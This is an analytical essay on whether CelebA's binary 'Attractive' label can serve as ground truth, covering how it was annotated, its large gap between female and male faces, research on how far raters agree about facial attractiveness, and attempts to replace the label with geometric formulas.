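# The "Attractive" label in CelebA: whether it can be ground truth, and what models trained on it learn

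## What CelebA's "Attractive" label is and who assigned it

CelebA (CelebFaces Attributes Dataset) is a collection of 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities. MMLAB, a laboratory at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, released it in 2015 for research in computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images. Each photograph has forty yes-or-no labels, called attributes, about the pictured face. Most of them name something a viewer could point to, such as eyeglasses, bangs or a moustache. A few, including "Attractive", call for a judgement.

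Researchers use CelebA to train and test models that recognise facial attributes and models that edit or generate faces. They also use it to study algorithmic fairness, comparing how a model treats different groups of people. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 558 fairness papers from 2014 to mid-2021 and found CelebA in 16 of them, making it the seventh most used dataset in the field. Several fairness studies have a model predict the "Attractive" label and compare the results for men and women.

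Training a model this way treats the "Attractive" label as the correct answer for each face. Whether it can be a correct answer, and to what question, depends on how the label was assigned, and there is little public information about that.

### Where the images and labels came from

The images are older than the labels. *Deep Learning Face Representation by Joint Identification-Verification* (Sun, Wang and Tang, 2014) used CelebFaces+, which has the same 202,599 images of 10,177 celebrities as CelebA, to train a system that decides whether two photographs show the same person. This required many pictures of each person, which are available online for celebrities. *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2014) then added 40 attribute labels to each image, about 8.1 million in total. The company that assigned the labels also marked five points on every face (the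 eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth). It labelled and marked a smaller set, LFWA, of 13,233 images in the same way.

Liu and colleagues describe CelebA's pictures as the work of professional photographers, so the annotators who assigned the "Attractive" label were looking at celebrities in professional pictures rather than a sample of the public. The label applies to a single image. CelebA has about twenty images of each celebrity, and the same actor can be labeled "Attractive" in one and not in another.

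CelebA's attribute file lists each image's name followed by forty values, 1 for yes and -1 for no, with no option for "somewhat" or "cannot tell". TensorFlow, a machine-learning software library whose catalogue includes CelebA, converts these values to true and false and lists all forty attribute names, each beside a blank description field. MMLAB's *CelebA Dialog* later relabelled bangs, eyeglasses, beard, smiling and age by degree, but left "Attractive" as a yes-or-no label.

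### How a classifier learns the label

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, here "Attractive" and not. For each image $x$, a neural network computes a number $f(x)$ and converts it to a probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-f(x)})$. Training compares that probability with the label $y$, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, using a penalty called the cross-entropy loss:

$$-\left[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

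Suppose the network gives a face a 0.9 probability of being labeled attractive. If the label is yes, the penalty is 0.11. If the label is no, the penalty is 2.30, about twenty times as large. Training adjusts the network's weights over many images to reduce the total penalty. The calculation is the same whatever the labels mean. If the company had chosen the labels by tossing coins, the same penalties would apply, although little in the images would help the network predict the labels.

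Liu and colleagues used this loss inside a longer pipeline. One network located the face. They first trained another network to tell about eight thousand celebrities apart, then trained it on the attributes and used it to turn each face into a list of numerical features. Simpler classifiers used those features to make the final yes-or-no decision for each attribute. The researchers split the images by person, using eight thousand people to train the networks, another thousand to train the final classifiers, and the last thousand for testing. A model therefore cannot do well on the test by memorizing which celebrities the annotators labeled attractive.

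The usual score is accuracy, the share of test images on which the model's answer matches the label. Liu and colleagues reported 81% for "Attractive", compared with 98% for "Male", 99% for "Eyeglasses" and an average of 87% over all forty attributes. Such figures mean little without the base rate, the share of images that carry the label. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives the example of a model that never predicts a rare event and is 99.93% accurate over a century of daily predictions, even though it misses all 25 occurrences. About half the images in CelebA are labelled "Attractive", so a model that always answered yes would score about 51%, and 81% is a real success at predicting the label.

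### Three meanings of "ground truth"

Machine-learning researchers use *ground truth* to mean the answers they train and score a model against. The term covers at least three different things, though the differences are barely noticeable for most of CelebA's attributes.

Ground truth can be a fact about the face, such as whether a person in a photograph is wearing eyeglasses. An annotator who misses the eyeglasses has made a mistake, even if every other annotator missed them too. For "Attractive" to be ground truth in this sense, attractiveness would have to be a property of the face that people can get wrong. Kolling, Araujo and colleagues (2022) came close to building such labels in *Mitigating Bias in Facial Analysis Systems by Incorporating Label Diversity*, where they computed new ones from facial symmetry, the golden ratio and Renaissance rules of proportion. The ratio between two distances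 on a face is a fact, but no measurement of the face alone can establish whether that ratio amounts to attractiveness.

Ground truth can also be a consensus, meaning the answer most viewers in some population would give. A single annotator can then be wrong by disagreeing with the majority, and asking more people can correct the error. But the consensus depends on the population. Most twenty-five-year-olds in one country might give a different answer from most sixty-year-olds in another, and neither group would be wrong about its own consensus.

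Ground truth can also mean a record of an annotator's answer. The label is then correct if the annotator gave that answer and the file records it accurately. *Fairness GAN* (Sattigeri, Hoffman and colleagues, 2018) explicitly assumes that "Attractive" represents "the labeler's judgment". *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (Park and He, 2026) likewise treats the label as a product of the annotators' subjective judgements rather than as objective ground truth.

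An annotator might mark a photograph as not attractive when nine out of ten other viewers from the same population would call it attractive. The label would be correct as a record of the annotator's judgment but wrong as a statement of the consensus. As a claim about the face itself, it could be right or wrong, since the nine could be mistaken. A model that reproduces the label is scored as correct in all three cases, because accuracy measures only whether the output matches the label. An accuracy of 81% therefore doesn't show whether the model has learned to predict individual annotators' judgments, the consensus, or a fact about the face. Choosing between these interpretations requires knowing what the annotators did.

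### The annotators

Liu and colleagues state in one sentence that "a professional labeling company" annotated the images. In a footnote, they assume that each image in the underlying collections has one "dominant" face, on which "users" based the tags. They do not explain who these users were or whether the word refers to the company's staff. MMLAB's *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*, the project's web page, has no account of the labelling. It carries a notice that the laboratory is not responsible for "the content nor the meaning of these images".

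Nearly everything else comes from one email exchange. Böhlen and colleagues (2017), in *Server, server in the cloud. Who is the fairest in the crowd?*, were studying how neural networks handle the "Attractive" label and wrote to Ziwei Liu, the first author of the CelebA paper. They exchanged about a dozen messages in June and July 2017. Based on these, they report that the annotators were 50 paid men and women, aged 20 to 30, recruited in mainland China, who worked during a three-month development phase. Sattigeri and colleagues repeat this description a year later, but they quote it from Böhlen and colleagues and so don't independently confirm it. There is no particular reason to doubt the description, but it is one researcher's recollection, about two years after the release, reported second-hand.

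The description helps in one respect. If the label reflects any consensus, the consensus belongs to young adults in mainland China in the middle of the 2010s. What it leaves out is mostly what one would need in order to say whether there was a consensus at all. As Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, point out, the creators gave neither a description of how the values came about nor an estimate of their consistency. Several gaps bear directly on "Attractive":

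- The wording of the question. "Is this person attractive?" asks for a fact, "Do you find this person attractive?" asks for the annotator's own taste, and "Would most people find this person attractive?" asks for a guess about other people. The annotators may well have read the question in Chinese, in which case even the word "attractive" is a translation.
- Any definition, including where to draw the line. Attractiveness comes in degrees, and a yes-or-no label needs a threshold. Two annotators could rank a thousand faces in exactly the same order and still disagree on hundreds of labels, because one says yes to the top third and the other to the top two thirds. Even "Eyeglasses" needs a definition: when Wu and colleagues had two people label the same images, they split over a pair of glasses pushed up on someone's head.
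- The number of people who labelled each image. If it was one, the label is a single person's answer. If it was five or ten, the label could be a fair estimate of what the group as a whole thought.
- The rule for settling disagreements. A majority vote, a supervisor's decision and a discussion until everyone agrees can give three different labels for the same face. For their own audit of twelve more objective attributes, Wu and colleagues did state a rule: two people labelled each image separately and then reconsidered the cases on which they differed until they reached a consensus.
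- What the annotators had in front of them. CelebA exists both as original web images and as versions cropped to the face, and Wu and colleagues could not establish which the company used. They suspect that some apparent errors on necklaces and neckties arose because the annotators could see more than the crop shows. For "Attractive", the wider picture would bring in clothes, figure and setting. Nor is it known whether the annotators saw the celebrities' names, or recognised them.

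The released file has one value per image for each attribute and doesn't identify the annotators, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a "yes" was unanimous or narrow, or how one annotator's habits differed from another's. Other researchers can only label the faces again and compare. When Wu and colleagues did this, their two annotators often disagreed on "Attractive".

### How fast they worked

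Böhlen and colleagues also give a flawed estimate of the annotators' pace. Assuming that the 50 workers labelled images eight hours a day, seven days a week, for three months, they estimate that each worker labelled about 70 images an hour. At forty attributes an image, that means "about 50 unique decisions a minute". They find some errors unsurprising given that workload.

The step from 70 images an hour to about 50 decisions a minute is sound (70 × 40 ÷ 60 is 47). The 70 itself is the problem. Divide 202,599 images among 50 workers and each has 4,052 to label. Ninety days of eight hours make 720 hours. That is 5.6 images an hour, or a little under four decisions a minute, with some sixteen seconds for each. Changing the assumptions within reason does not close the gap:

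| Assumptions (50 workers, eight-hour days) | Images per worker-hour | Decisions per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days, each image labelled once | 5.6 | 3.8 |
| The same, with LFWA's 13,233 images added | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Five-day weeks (65 days), each image labelled once | 7.8 | 5.2 |
| 90 days, three people labelling each image | 16.9 | 11.3 |
| Estimate by Böhlen and colleagues | 70 | 47 |

At 70 images an hour, the 50 workers would have gone through the whole collection about twelve times in three months, or once in 58 hours each, a little over seven working days. Either is possible. Perhaps a dozen people labelled every image, or perhaps the labelling took up a week or two of a "development phase" that was mostly spent on other work. Böhlen and colleagues don't propose either explanation, and the facts they report don't support one over the other.

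With the correction, noise in the labels can no longer be explained by exhausted workers having about a second for each decision. Their description of the annotators as working long hours has no other visible support, and they call the annotators poorly paid without giving pay figures. The sixteen-second figure doesn't show that the annotators thought carefully about every face, because it is an average over the longest time the work could have taken. How long the annotators actually looked at a face before answering is unknown.

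### The "Male" label

Many studies of "Attractive" break their results down by sex using "Male", another of CelebA's forty attributes. CelebA has no "Female" attribute, so researchers read a value of -1 on "Male" as female, as *Illumination and Shadows in Head Rotation* (2023) does in its description of the dataset.

Park and He explain that the "Male" label records perceived sex, because someone looked at a photograph and put the person in one of two categories by appearance. It does not record biological sex or how the person identifies, and it has no category for people who are neither male nor female. As with "Attractive", the documentation has little on who made the decision or how they handled ambiguous cases. Sattigeri and colleagues use the attribute as given and say that they will not discuss the social construction of gender or the reason for the attribute's name.

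"Male" is nonetheless a far more consistent label than "Attractive". Wu and colleagues found 5,068 pairs of duplicate pictures in CelebA, and the "Male" labels conflicted in only 12 of them, making it the most consistent attribute after adjusting for base rates. It can therefore be used to group images by whether the people in them look male to others, which is all the comparisons below require.

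### How many faces carry the "Attractive" label

Dataset Ninja, a catalogue of image datasets, counts 103,833 images with the "Attractive" label, or 51.25% of the total, and 84,434 with the "Male" label, or 41.7%. "Attractive" is the closest of the forty attributes to an even split, according to the figures in *Deep Imbalanced Learning for Face Recognition and Attribute Prediction* (2018). This helps with training because a model sees plenty of examples of both answers. But there is no obvious reason why about half the images should have the label, given that they are professional photographs of celebrities. The split could reflect whom the annotators considered attractive, or an instruction to divide the faces roughly in two. We can't tell which without the wording of the question they were asked.

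The even split conceals a very uneven one between the sexes. Kolling and colleagues set aside photographs taken from the side, which left them with mostly frontal faces, and reported that 53% of these were attractive according to the label. Of the attractive images 76.7% were female, and of the rest 38.3%. For every 1,000 images, that works out as follows:

| | Female | Male | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
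| "Attractive" | 407 | 123 | 530 |
| Not "Attractive" | 180 | 290 | 470 |
| Total | 587 | 413 | 1,000 |

About 69% of the female faces (407 of 587) and 30% of the male faces (123 of 413) therefore have the "Attractive" label. *Through a fair looking-glass* (2022) reports a direct count of 67.91% and 27.93% for CelebA's full training set, which includes side views. The gap is about 40 percentage points in both sources.

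The gap has several possible causes, and the counts don't show which of them apply. The annotators may have applied a more generous standard to women. In the pictures, female celebrities may more often appear young, made up and posed for a portrait. The question may also have meant something different to the annotators when the face was a man's. Park and He raise similar possibilities for the patterns they find in the labels, and conclude that they cannot tell from their analyses which apply either.

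Whatever its cause, the gap affects how to interpret a model's accuracy. Based on the figures in the table, answering yes for every image labelled female and no for every image labelled male would be right 69.7% of the time. Always answering yes would be right a little over 50% of the time, and the network that Liu and colleagues trained on the images is right 81% of the time. A model could therefore achieve well over half of the improvement from 50% to 81% by learning to tell men from women. Finding out whether a given network does this requires experiments.

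## The view that attractiveness is a shared standard a label can approximate

If most people agree about which faces are attractive, a "yes" in CelebA can be a measurement, perhaps a rough one, of a shared standard rather than just one annotator's opinion. On this view, an annotator who departs from the standard has made an error. As with other rough measurements, such errors can be reduced by collecting more labels for each face and writing clearer rules. The label is then ground truth in the sense of a consensus, which requires only that viewers tend to give the same answers.

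Decades of psychological research support the claim that people agree about who is attractive. Kolling and colleagues cite findings of very high agreement within and across cultures when they introduce their work on CelebA. How well those findings support the label depends on what the researchers correlated.

### How far people agree

Kolling and colleagues, like many others, rely on a review by Langlois, Kalakanis and colleagues (2000), *Maxims or Myths of Beauty?* Langlois and colleagues searched the literature from 1932 to June 1999, started with more than 1,800 empirical articles and ran eleven meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies into one estimate. Four of the eleven concern agreement between raters. In most of the underlying studies, people rated photographs on a graded scale or ranked them. The review left out studies that compared disfigured faces with others. Including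 them would have made agreement look higher than it is for ordinary faces.

They report agreement in two ways, both as correlations, where 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated:

| Raters and faces | Studies | Averaged ratings | Single pairs of raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult faces, same culture and ethnicity | 67 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Children's faces, same culture and ethnicity | 20 | 0.85 | 0.21 |
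| Different ethnic groups within a country | 6 | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| Different countries | 9 | 0.94 | 0.71 |

The pair figures measure how closely one person's scores track another's, and the figures for averaged ratings measure how closely a panel's average would track that of a second panel of the same size and kind. Langlois and colleagues discuss only the averaged figures, which they prefer because they want to know how raters in general would agree. From these they conclude that beauty is not simply in the eye of the beholder and suggest "a possibly universal standard".

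Both columns describe the same ratings, and the Spearman–Brown formula, which dates from 1910, connects them. Suppose that a rater's score for a face is the sum of a part that all raters share and a remainder peculiar to that rater, which might be a stable private taste, a passing mood or a slip of the finger. If two raters correlate at $r$, the shared part accounts for a fraction $r$ of the variation in each rater's scores, and the remainder for $1-r$. Averaging $k$ raters leaves the shared part as it was. The remainders partly cancel out, and their variation falls to $(1-r)/k$. The reliability of the average is the fraction of its variation that comes from the shared part:

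$$R_k = \frac{r}{r + (1-r)/k} = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

If any two raters' scores correlate at 0.3, the mean of 10 raters' scores has a reliability of 3/3.7, or 0.81, and the mean of 60 raters' scores has a reliability of 18/18.7, or 0.96. The larger panel's mean is more reliable even though any two of its raters still correlate at only 0.3.

The same people can therefore agree weakly as individuals and almost perfectly as panels. In an extreme case from the review, a sample of 100 raters from two ethnic groups in a 1964 study by J. G. Martin, pairs of raters correlated at only 0.06, but the average of all 100 had a reliability of 0.86. A highly reliable average shows that some shared taste exists, but not that it makes up much of any one person's judgement.

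### Whether the agreement crosses cultures

In the table, agreement between single pairs of raters is higher across countries (0.71) than within a culture (0.47). This would be surprising, but most of the difference comes from J. R. Udry's 1965 comparison of Britain and the United States, which supplies 10,517 of the 12,146 raters in the cross-cultural analysis and reports a correlation of 0.75. Weighting all seventeen samples by their number of raters reproduces the published 0.71, but leaving out Udry's lowers it to about 0.42. The seventeen values run from 0.01 to 0.95. The highest are hard to believe for two individuals and may be correlations between group averages that the analysis treated as correlations between single pairs.

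Pooling countries also has a deeper problem, because the Spearman–Brown formula treats raters as interchangeable, each giving a noisy measure of the same standard. The review lists a reliability of 0.99 for the averaged ratings in a 1993 study by D. Jones and K. Hill, which had 376 raters from five populations. *Cross-Cultural Agreement in Facial Attractiveness Preferences* (Coetzee, Greeff and colleagues, 2014) reports that in the same study, American, Brazilian and Russian students agreed closely with one another, as did Indigenous adults in Paraguay and Venezuela, but correlations between the students and the Indigenous adults were much lower and mostly not statistically significant. Both descriptions can be right, because a second panel with the same mix of people would reproduce the pooled average almost exactly, even though the mix contains two rather different standards.

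Coetzee and colleagues avoided this in their own experiment by averaging each group's ratings separately and correlating the averages. White students in Scotland and Black students in South Africa rated 83 Scottish and 96 African faces on a seven-point scale, with 23 to 32 people assigned to each set of faces. The two groups' averages correlated at 0.62 over all the faces, 0.75 for the Scottish faces and 0.49 for the African faces, falling to 0.37 for African men's faces. Noise in the averages can't explain the low correlations, because each panel's average had a reliability above 0.92.

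Coetzee and colleagues attribute the difference to familiarity. About half of the students at the South African university were of European descent, while only about 2% of students at the Scottish university were African. When judging African women, the South African raters also relied more on skin colour and the Scottish raters more on face shape.

More recent work has mostly found agreement, with similar limits. In *Self-reported social media use does not affect cross-cultural consensus in first impressions*, Fiala, Wacewicz and colleagues (2026) had people in seven countries, from Colombia to Vietnam, rate 195 Czech faces from 0 to 100. Raters agreed substantially regardless of how much they used social media, although the researchers had expected heavy users to agree more because they see many of the same faces. Agreement was closer between samples from the same country. In *Perceived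 attractiveness of Czech faces across 10 cultures*, Kočnar, Saribay and Kleisner (2019) identify preferences the raters may share. Across samples from ten countries, people generally preferred faces closer to the average and more feminine in shape, for men as well as women.

Both of those studies used only Czech faces, and the choice of faces can change the result. *Congruence in European and Asian perception of Vietnamese facial attractiveness* (2023) compared Czechs of European origin, Czechs of Vietnamese origin and people in Vietnam. The three groups' ratings of Vietnamese faces didn't differ significantly, whereas in an earlier study by the same team, raters in Vietnam disagreed with both Czech groups about Czech faces. Failing to find a difference is weaker evidence of agreement than finding a high correlation, although the team thinks its result reflects real consensus. *Facial attractiveness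 and preference of sexual dimorphism* (2021) describes the literature on distant countries as increasingly mixed.

The findings suggest that people share some taste in faces, much of it across countries, but agree less about kinds of faces that one of the groups seldom sees. According to the only available description, CelebA's annotators were young adults in mainland China. Their consensus probably overlaps with that of viewers elsewhere, but the amount of overlap may vary between groups of celebrities. The experimental photographs were also much plainer than CelebA's. Fiala and colleagues used portraits of people with neutral expressions, identical black T-shirts, and no make-up or jewellery. Agreement about such portraits may not extend to professional pictures of celebrities, in which styling and lighting also vary.

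### From an average to a single yes or no

CelebA has no averages, only one yes or no for each image from an unknown number of people. The formula can show how much that number matters. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve, that the line between yes and no falls in the middle, and that two raters again correlate at 0.3. The last column below shows how often a yes-or-no label made from $k$ raters' average would match the answer given by the average of an unlimited number of such raters:

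| Raters per image | Reliability of the average score | Labels that match the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 68% |
| 3 | 0.56 | 77% |
| 5 | 0.68 | 81% |
| 10 | 0.81 | 86% |
| 20 | 0.90 | 90% |
| 60 | 0.96 | 94% |

A single rater's mark matches the consensus for about two-thirds of faces, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Two single raters would agree with each other on only 60% of faces. Even 60 raters put about 6% of faces on the wrong side of the line, mostly faces close to it, where a small error can change the answer. Quoting the 0.90 of Langlois and colleagues in support of a one-person label therefore greatly overstates how reliable that label is.

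These figures are also optimistic because they are based on the assumption that every rater uses the same cutoff for "attractive", and correlations don't reveal differences in strictness. Adding more raters only brings the label closer to their average cutoff. A written definition, or example faces on either side of the cutoff, would address these differences more directly, and this is what "better rules" would mean in practice.

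Noisy labels can still support this view, because a model can do much of the averaging itself. Suppose 70% of annotators would call a certain kind of face attractive, and each image of such a face goes to one annotator at random. The average cross-entropy loss is then lowest when the model gives these faces a probability of 0.7. With enough images, the model can approach the consensus even though each individual answer is unreliable. This works only for errors without a pattern. If annotators as a group are more likely to call a face attractive in a well-lit studio portrait, the model learns that bias too, and adding more images or more annotators of the same kind will not remove it.

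The accuracy of trained models suggests that CelebA's labels are more reliable than single raters' marks usually are. If single raters' marks correlated at 0.3, a model that predicted the consensus perfectly would match only 68% of them. At 0.47, the within-culture correlation reported by Langlois and colleagues, it would match about 74%. The network in the original CelebA paper matched 81% of the dataset's labels. The labeling company may have combined several answers for each image, or its annotators may have agreed more than raters usually do. High agreement would be easy to reach if the annotators all tended to label young women attractive, because the dataset includes both sexes and a range of ages. Either explanation would make the label a better measure of the consensus, but under the second, much of that consensus would be about sex and age, which is less than most people mean by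 a shared standard of beauty.

### Datasets that set out to measure a consensus

Other researchers have built face datasets in the way this view recommends. *Facial Attractiveness Prediction in Live Streaming* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called LiveBeauty and compares it with earlier datasets, including SCUT-FBP5500, a widely used set from 2018.

| | CelebA | SCUT-FBP5500 | LiveBeauty |
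|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 202,599 | 5,500 | 10,000 |
| Annotators | Reportedly 50; number per image unknown | 60 | 20, all of whom rated every image |
| Answer | Yes or no | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 |
| Attributes | 40 | Attractiveness | Attractiveness |

For LiveBeauty, Li and colleagues took faces from recordings on a popular live-streaming platform and used software to discard small, blurred, strongly turned and duplicate ones. Twenty people then rated all 10,000 faces in a laboratory with fixed lighting and viewing distance, seeing each face on a phone screen for ten seconds. They practised on 50 extra images first, rested for at least five minutes after every 50 faces, and rated at most 250 faces a day, so the work took each of them at least 40 days. The label is the mean of the 20 scores. Most means lie near 3, the middle of the scale, as one would expect if most faces are about average in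 attractiveness.

Li and colleagues also decided in advance to exclude as unreliable any rater whose ranking of the faces correlated below 0.75 (presumably with the panel's average) or who had more than 2% outlying scores. All 20 raters stayed in, so the rule did not inflate agreement by removing people who disagreed. If the comparison was with the panel's average, pairs of raters must have correlated at roughly 0.5 or more, somewhat above the within-culture figure in the meta-analysis. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the mean of 20 such raters has a reliability of about 0.95.

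This comes much closer to a measurement than anything CelebA documents. Mean ratings of 2.9 and 3.1 show that two faces scored almost the same, but labels of no and yes wouldn't show how close they were. Yes-or-no answers can still produce a graded score. Two of the datasets that Li and colleagues list collected such answers from 20 annotators, and the share who said yes is a graded score if it is recorded.

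Such a procedure would also have been feasible for CelebA. At ten seconds a rating, 50 annotators working eight-hour days could have given every image 20 attractiveness ratings in about 28 days. Nobody did this, probably because the annotators would also have had 39 other attributes to label.

Even LiveBeauty measures the consensus of a particular population. Li and colleagues chose a panel of 14 women and 6 men to match the platform's customers, and they reported who the raters were. The faces are all Asian. Another company with different customers could follow the same procedure and get different but equally correct scores for some of the same faces.

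If CelebA's label approximates a widely shared standard, a model trained on it should agree with scores from many raters on new faces. Liu, Li and colleagues (2019) provide a rough test in *Understanding Beauty via Deep Facial Features*. They trained classifiers on CelebA's forty attributes and ran them on 799 pictures of women, each rated by 25 people on a three-point scale, and on 2,222 faces of American adults, each rated by 12 people. The predicted "Attractive" label correlated with the human scores at only 0.21 in the first collection and 0.15 in the two combined. In the first collection, the predicted "Wearing Lipstick" label correlated slightly more strongly with the scores, at 0.25.

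These correlations are surprisingly low if the label and the scores measure the same thing. Reducing a graded score to yes or no weakens a correlation, but in the simplest case a perfect correlation of 1 would fall only to about 0.8. The test also can't distinguish a poor label from classifiers that transfer poorly to new photographs. The classifiers predicted "Male" for some pictures in the all-female collection, so they made mistakes on unfamiliar images. A better test would have a large panel rate CelebA's own images and compare the panel's scores with the existing labels.

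### Replacing opinion with geometry

If a shared standard exists, perhaps a formula can express it, and a computer could then label every face consistently without human raters. Kolling and colleagues tried this as part of an attempt to make models treat men and women more alike. They used three formulas, chosen because earlier research had found that each correlates with people's ratings.

Leaving out side views gave Kolling and colleagues 137,048 of the 162,770 training images to work with. Software located points on each face, such as the corners of the eyes, and they used these to score the face in three ways:

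- Golden ratio: how close the proportions between facial features come to 1.618.
- Symmetry: how much the two halves of the face differ on either side of a vertical line down the middle, with 0 as the ideal.
- Neoclassical canons: how far the face departs from proportions that Renaissance artists used as guides for drawing beautiful faces, again with 0 as the ideal.

To turn the scores into yes-or-no labels, they tried five cut-offs for each formula, looking for a fairly even split. For example, 51% of faces counted as attractive when the golden-ratio score had to be within 0.19 of 1.618. They trained a separate network on each set of new labels and tested every network against CelebA's original "Attractive" labels.

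The networks trained on the golden ratio matched the human label about 55% of the time, those trained on symmetry 51%, and those trained on the canons 43%. A network trained on the human label with the same images matched it 81% of the time. Changing the cut-offs moved these results by less than two percentage points. Symmetry did no better than guessing, and the canons did worse. Reversing the canons' predictions would have matched the label about 57% of the time, slightly more often than the golden ratio did.

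Most of this pattern seems to come from the sex of the people pictured. Kolling and colleagues report how many of the faces on each side of the line are male, which makes it possible to estimate the match one would expect if a formula had nothing in common with the human label except its split between men and women:

| Source of the training labels | Male share of "attractive" faces | Male share of the rest | Match expected from sex alone | Match of the trained network |
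|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden ratio (within 0.19) | 33% | 50% | 53% | 55.5% |
| Symmetry (below 4.2) | 42% | 41% | 50% | 51.0% |
| Canons (below 0.29) | 52% | 30% | 46% | 43.4% |
| CelebA's annotators | 23% | 62% | – | 80.7% |

The golden ratio favours women, as the annotators did, so it scores a little above half. The canons favour men and score below half, while symmetry favours neither. After allowing for these differences, two or three percentage points remain in either direction. This estimate is approximate because it uses the formulas' own labels, whereas the test used networks trained to imitate them, but it suggests that the formulas contributed very little.

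So these formulas, applied to these photographs, can't replace the annotators' answers or show that those answers are wrong. The main evidence that the formulas measure attractiveness is that they correlated with people's ratings in earlier studies. If they don't match people's answers here, there is no separate reason to trust them over the annotators.

The photographs may partly explain why the result is close to 50%. A smile or a slight turn of the head changes the measured distances between points on a face, and a symmetry score based on a fixed vertical line will rate a turned head as asymmetric. Kolling and colleagues list the variety of poses and expressions as a limitation, and they suspect that the canons are too restrictive to describe real faces. A network that learned its formula imperfectly would also push the result towards 50%.

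The result is only weak evidence against shared taste. People can agree about which faces are attractive without following any simple ratio. The three formulas leave out skin, hair, expression, apparent age and make-up, any of which could contribute to that agreement. The network's 81% accuracy shows that something visible in CelebA's pictures predicts the annotators' answers, but it doesn't show whether most viewers would share them.

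## The view that the label records its annotators' taste

On this view, the "Attractive" label records what its annotators thought of the photographs, so it can be sound data even if most viewers would disagree with them. A "yes" is evidence of the annotator's taste, and a viewer who would have said "no" has not found a mistake. A model trained on the label predicts the annotators' answers, and its makers should describe it that way.

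The view holds only if annotators disagree for reasons other than carelessness. If an annotator rejects a face because they are tired, the answer doesn't record their taste. The view therefore depends largely on how much of the disagreement between viewers is stable, which psychologists have measured.

### Telling private taste from noise

Two people's ratings of the same faces correlate at about 0.47 within a culture, according to the meta-analysis by Langlois and colleagues. That leaves plenty of room for disagreement, which could come from private taste or from noise. To tell which, researchers need each person to rate the same faces twice. Suppose most people give a face 3 out of 7 and one woman gives it 6. If she gives it 6 again a week later, she probably likes that face more than other people do. If she gives it 3, her first rating was probably noise.

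Johannes Hönekopp brought this method to the study of faces in 2006. Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, explain how it works and apply it to new data. Leaving out small effects of the session, the score that judge $j$ gives face $s$ on occasion $t$ is a sum:

$$y_{jst} = \mu + S_s + J_j + (JS)_{js} + e_{jst}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average. $S_s$ is shared taste, or how far above or below that average the judges in general place the face. $J_j$ is how generous the judge is with all faces. $(JS)_{js}$ is private taste, or this judge's particular liking for this face on both occasions. $e_{jst}$ is noise, or whatever changes from one occasion to the next. With only one rating per face from each judge, private taste could not be separated from noise.

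Hönekopp's beholder index is the private share of stable taste:

$$bi_1 = \frac{\operatorname{var}(JS)}{\operatorname{var}(JS)+\operatorname{var}(S)}$$

A second version, $bi_2$, adds the variance of $J$ to the numerator and denominator, which treats a person's generosity in rating as part of their taste rather than as a habit in how they use the scale.

Leder and colleagues had 95 heterosexual women, mostly psychology students in Vienna, rate 100 men's faces from 1 to 7 and return a week later to rate them again. They told about half the women to follow their personal taste and the others to predict what people in general would find attractive. The variation in the scores divided up as follows:

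| Source of variation | Own taste | Others' taste |
|---|---|---|
| Shared taste | 44.7% | 50.7% |
| Private taste | 25.7% | 19.2% |
| Generosity of the judge | 9.9% | 6.1% |
| Effects of the session | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| Remaining noise | 18.2% | 19.6% |

The private share was 36% for women following their own taste, or 44% with generosity included. It was over 70% when the same women rated abstract paintings. So a substantial part of taste in faces is private, though less than for abstract art.

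If these women had answered yes or no, each would have repeated her own answer a week later for an estimated 80% of the faces, and two different women would have agreed on about 65%. These estimates assume that scores follow a bell curve and that the line between yes and no falls in the middle. Guessing would be right for 50%, so one woman's answer is about half as useful for predicting another woman's as it is for predicting her own.

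CelebA's documentation doesn't say whether the annotators reported their own taste or guessed at other people's, and nobody outside the project knows. Faces' average scores under the two sets of instructions correlated at 0.98, so the wording hardly changed how the faces ranked. But the mean score was 2.97 for the women's own taste and 3.79 for the taste of others. If "yes" had meant a score above the middle of the scale, roughly 26% of answers would have been yes for their own taste and 45% for the taste of others. The wording of CelebA's instructions might therefore have contributed to its nearly even split between yes and no.

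### How the private share varies

Other studies have found both higher and lower figures. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* (Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie, 2018) used photographs of actors, singers and other celebrities from an internet image search, which are closer to CelebA's than most studies' photographs. Half of the celebrities were internationally famous, and the rest were famous only in their own countries and unknown to the British students who rated them.

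| Study | Faces | Private share of stable taste |
|---|---|---|
| Hönekopp, first experiment | People aged 16 to 37 | 49% |
| Leder and colleagues | White men of about the raters' age | 36% |
| Kramer and colleagues | Celebrities unknown to the raters, aged about 20 to 70 | 31% |
| Kramer and colleagues | Celebrities known to the raters | 42% |

Kramer and colleagues suggest that their figure for unknown faces is lower than Hönekopp's because their faces varied more in age. Students tend to agree that older faces are less attractive, so a collection with many older faces produces more agreement. The difference between 31% and 42% may mean little, because only ten people rated each trait and Kramer and colleagues found no consistent effect of familiarity across the six traits.

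The range of faces seems to matter in other studies too. In *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* (Lavan and Sutherland, 2024), about 30 people rated the attractiveness of 84 faces of people in their twenties to sixties, and shared taste clearly outweighed private taste. The two contributed about equally for silent video clips of 72 minor celebrities from a narrower age range. A study of voices, *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, also notes that Hönekopp's results differed considerably depending on how varied the faces were. There is therefore no fixed private share of taste in faces to apply to CelebA.

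Kramer and colleagues, like Lavan and Sutherland, collected both ratings in one sitting. A person's mood and memory of an earlier answer can last that long, so some of what these studies count as private taste may not have lasted a week. Leder and colleagues left a week between ratings in Vienna, which makes their estimate more convincing on this point.

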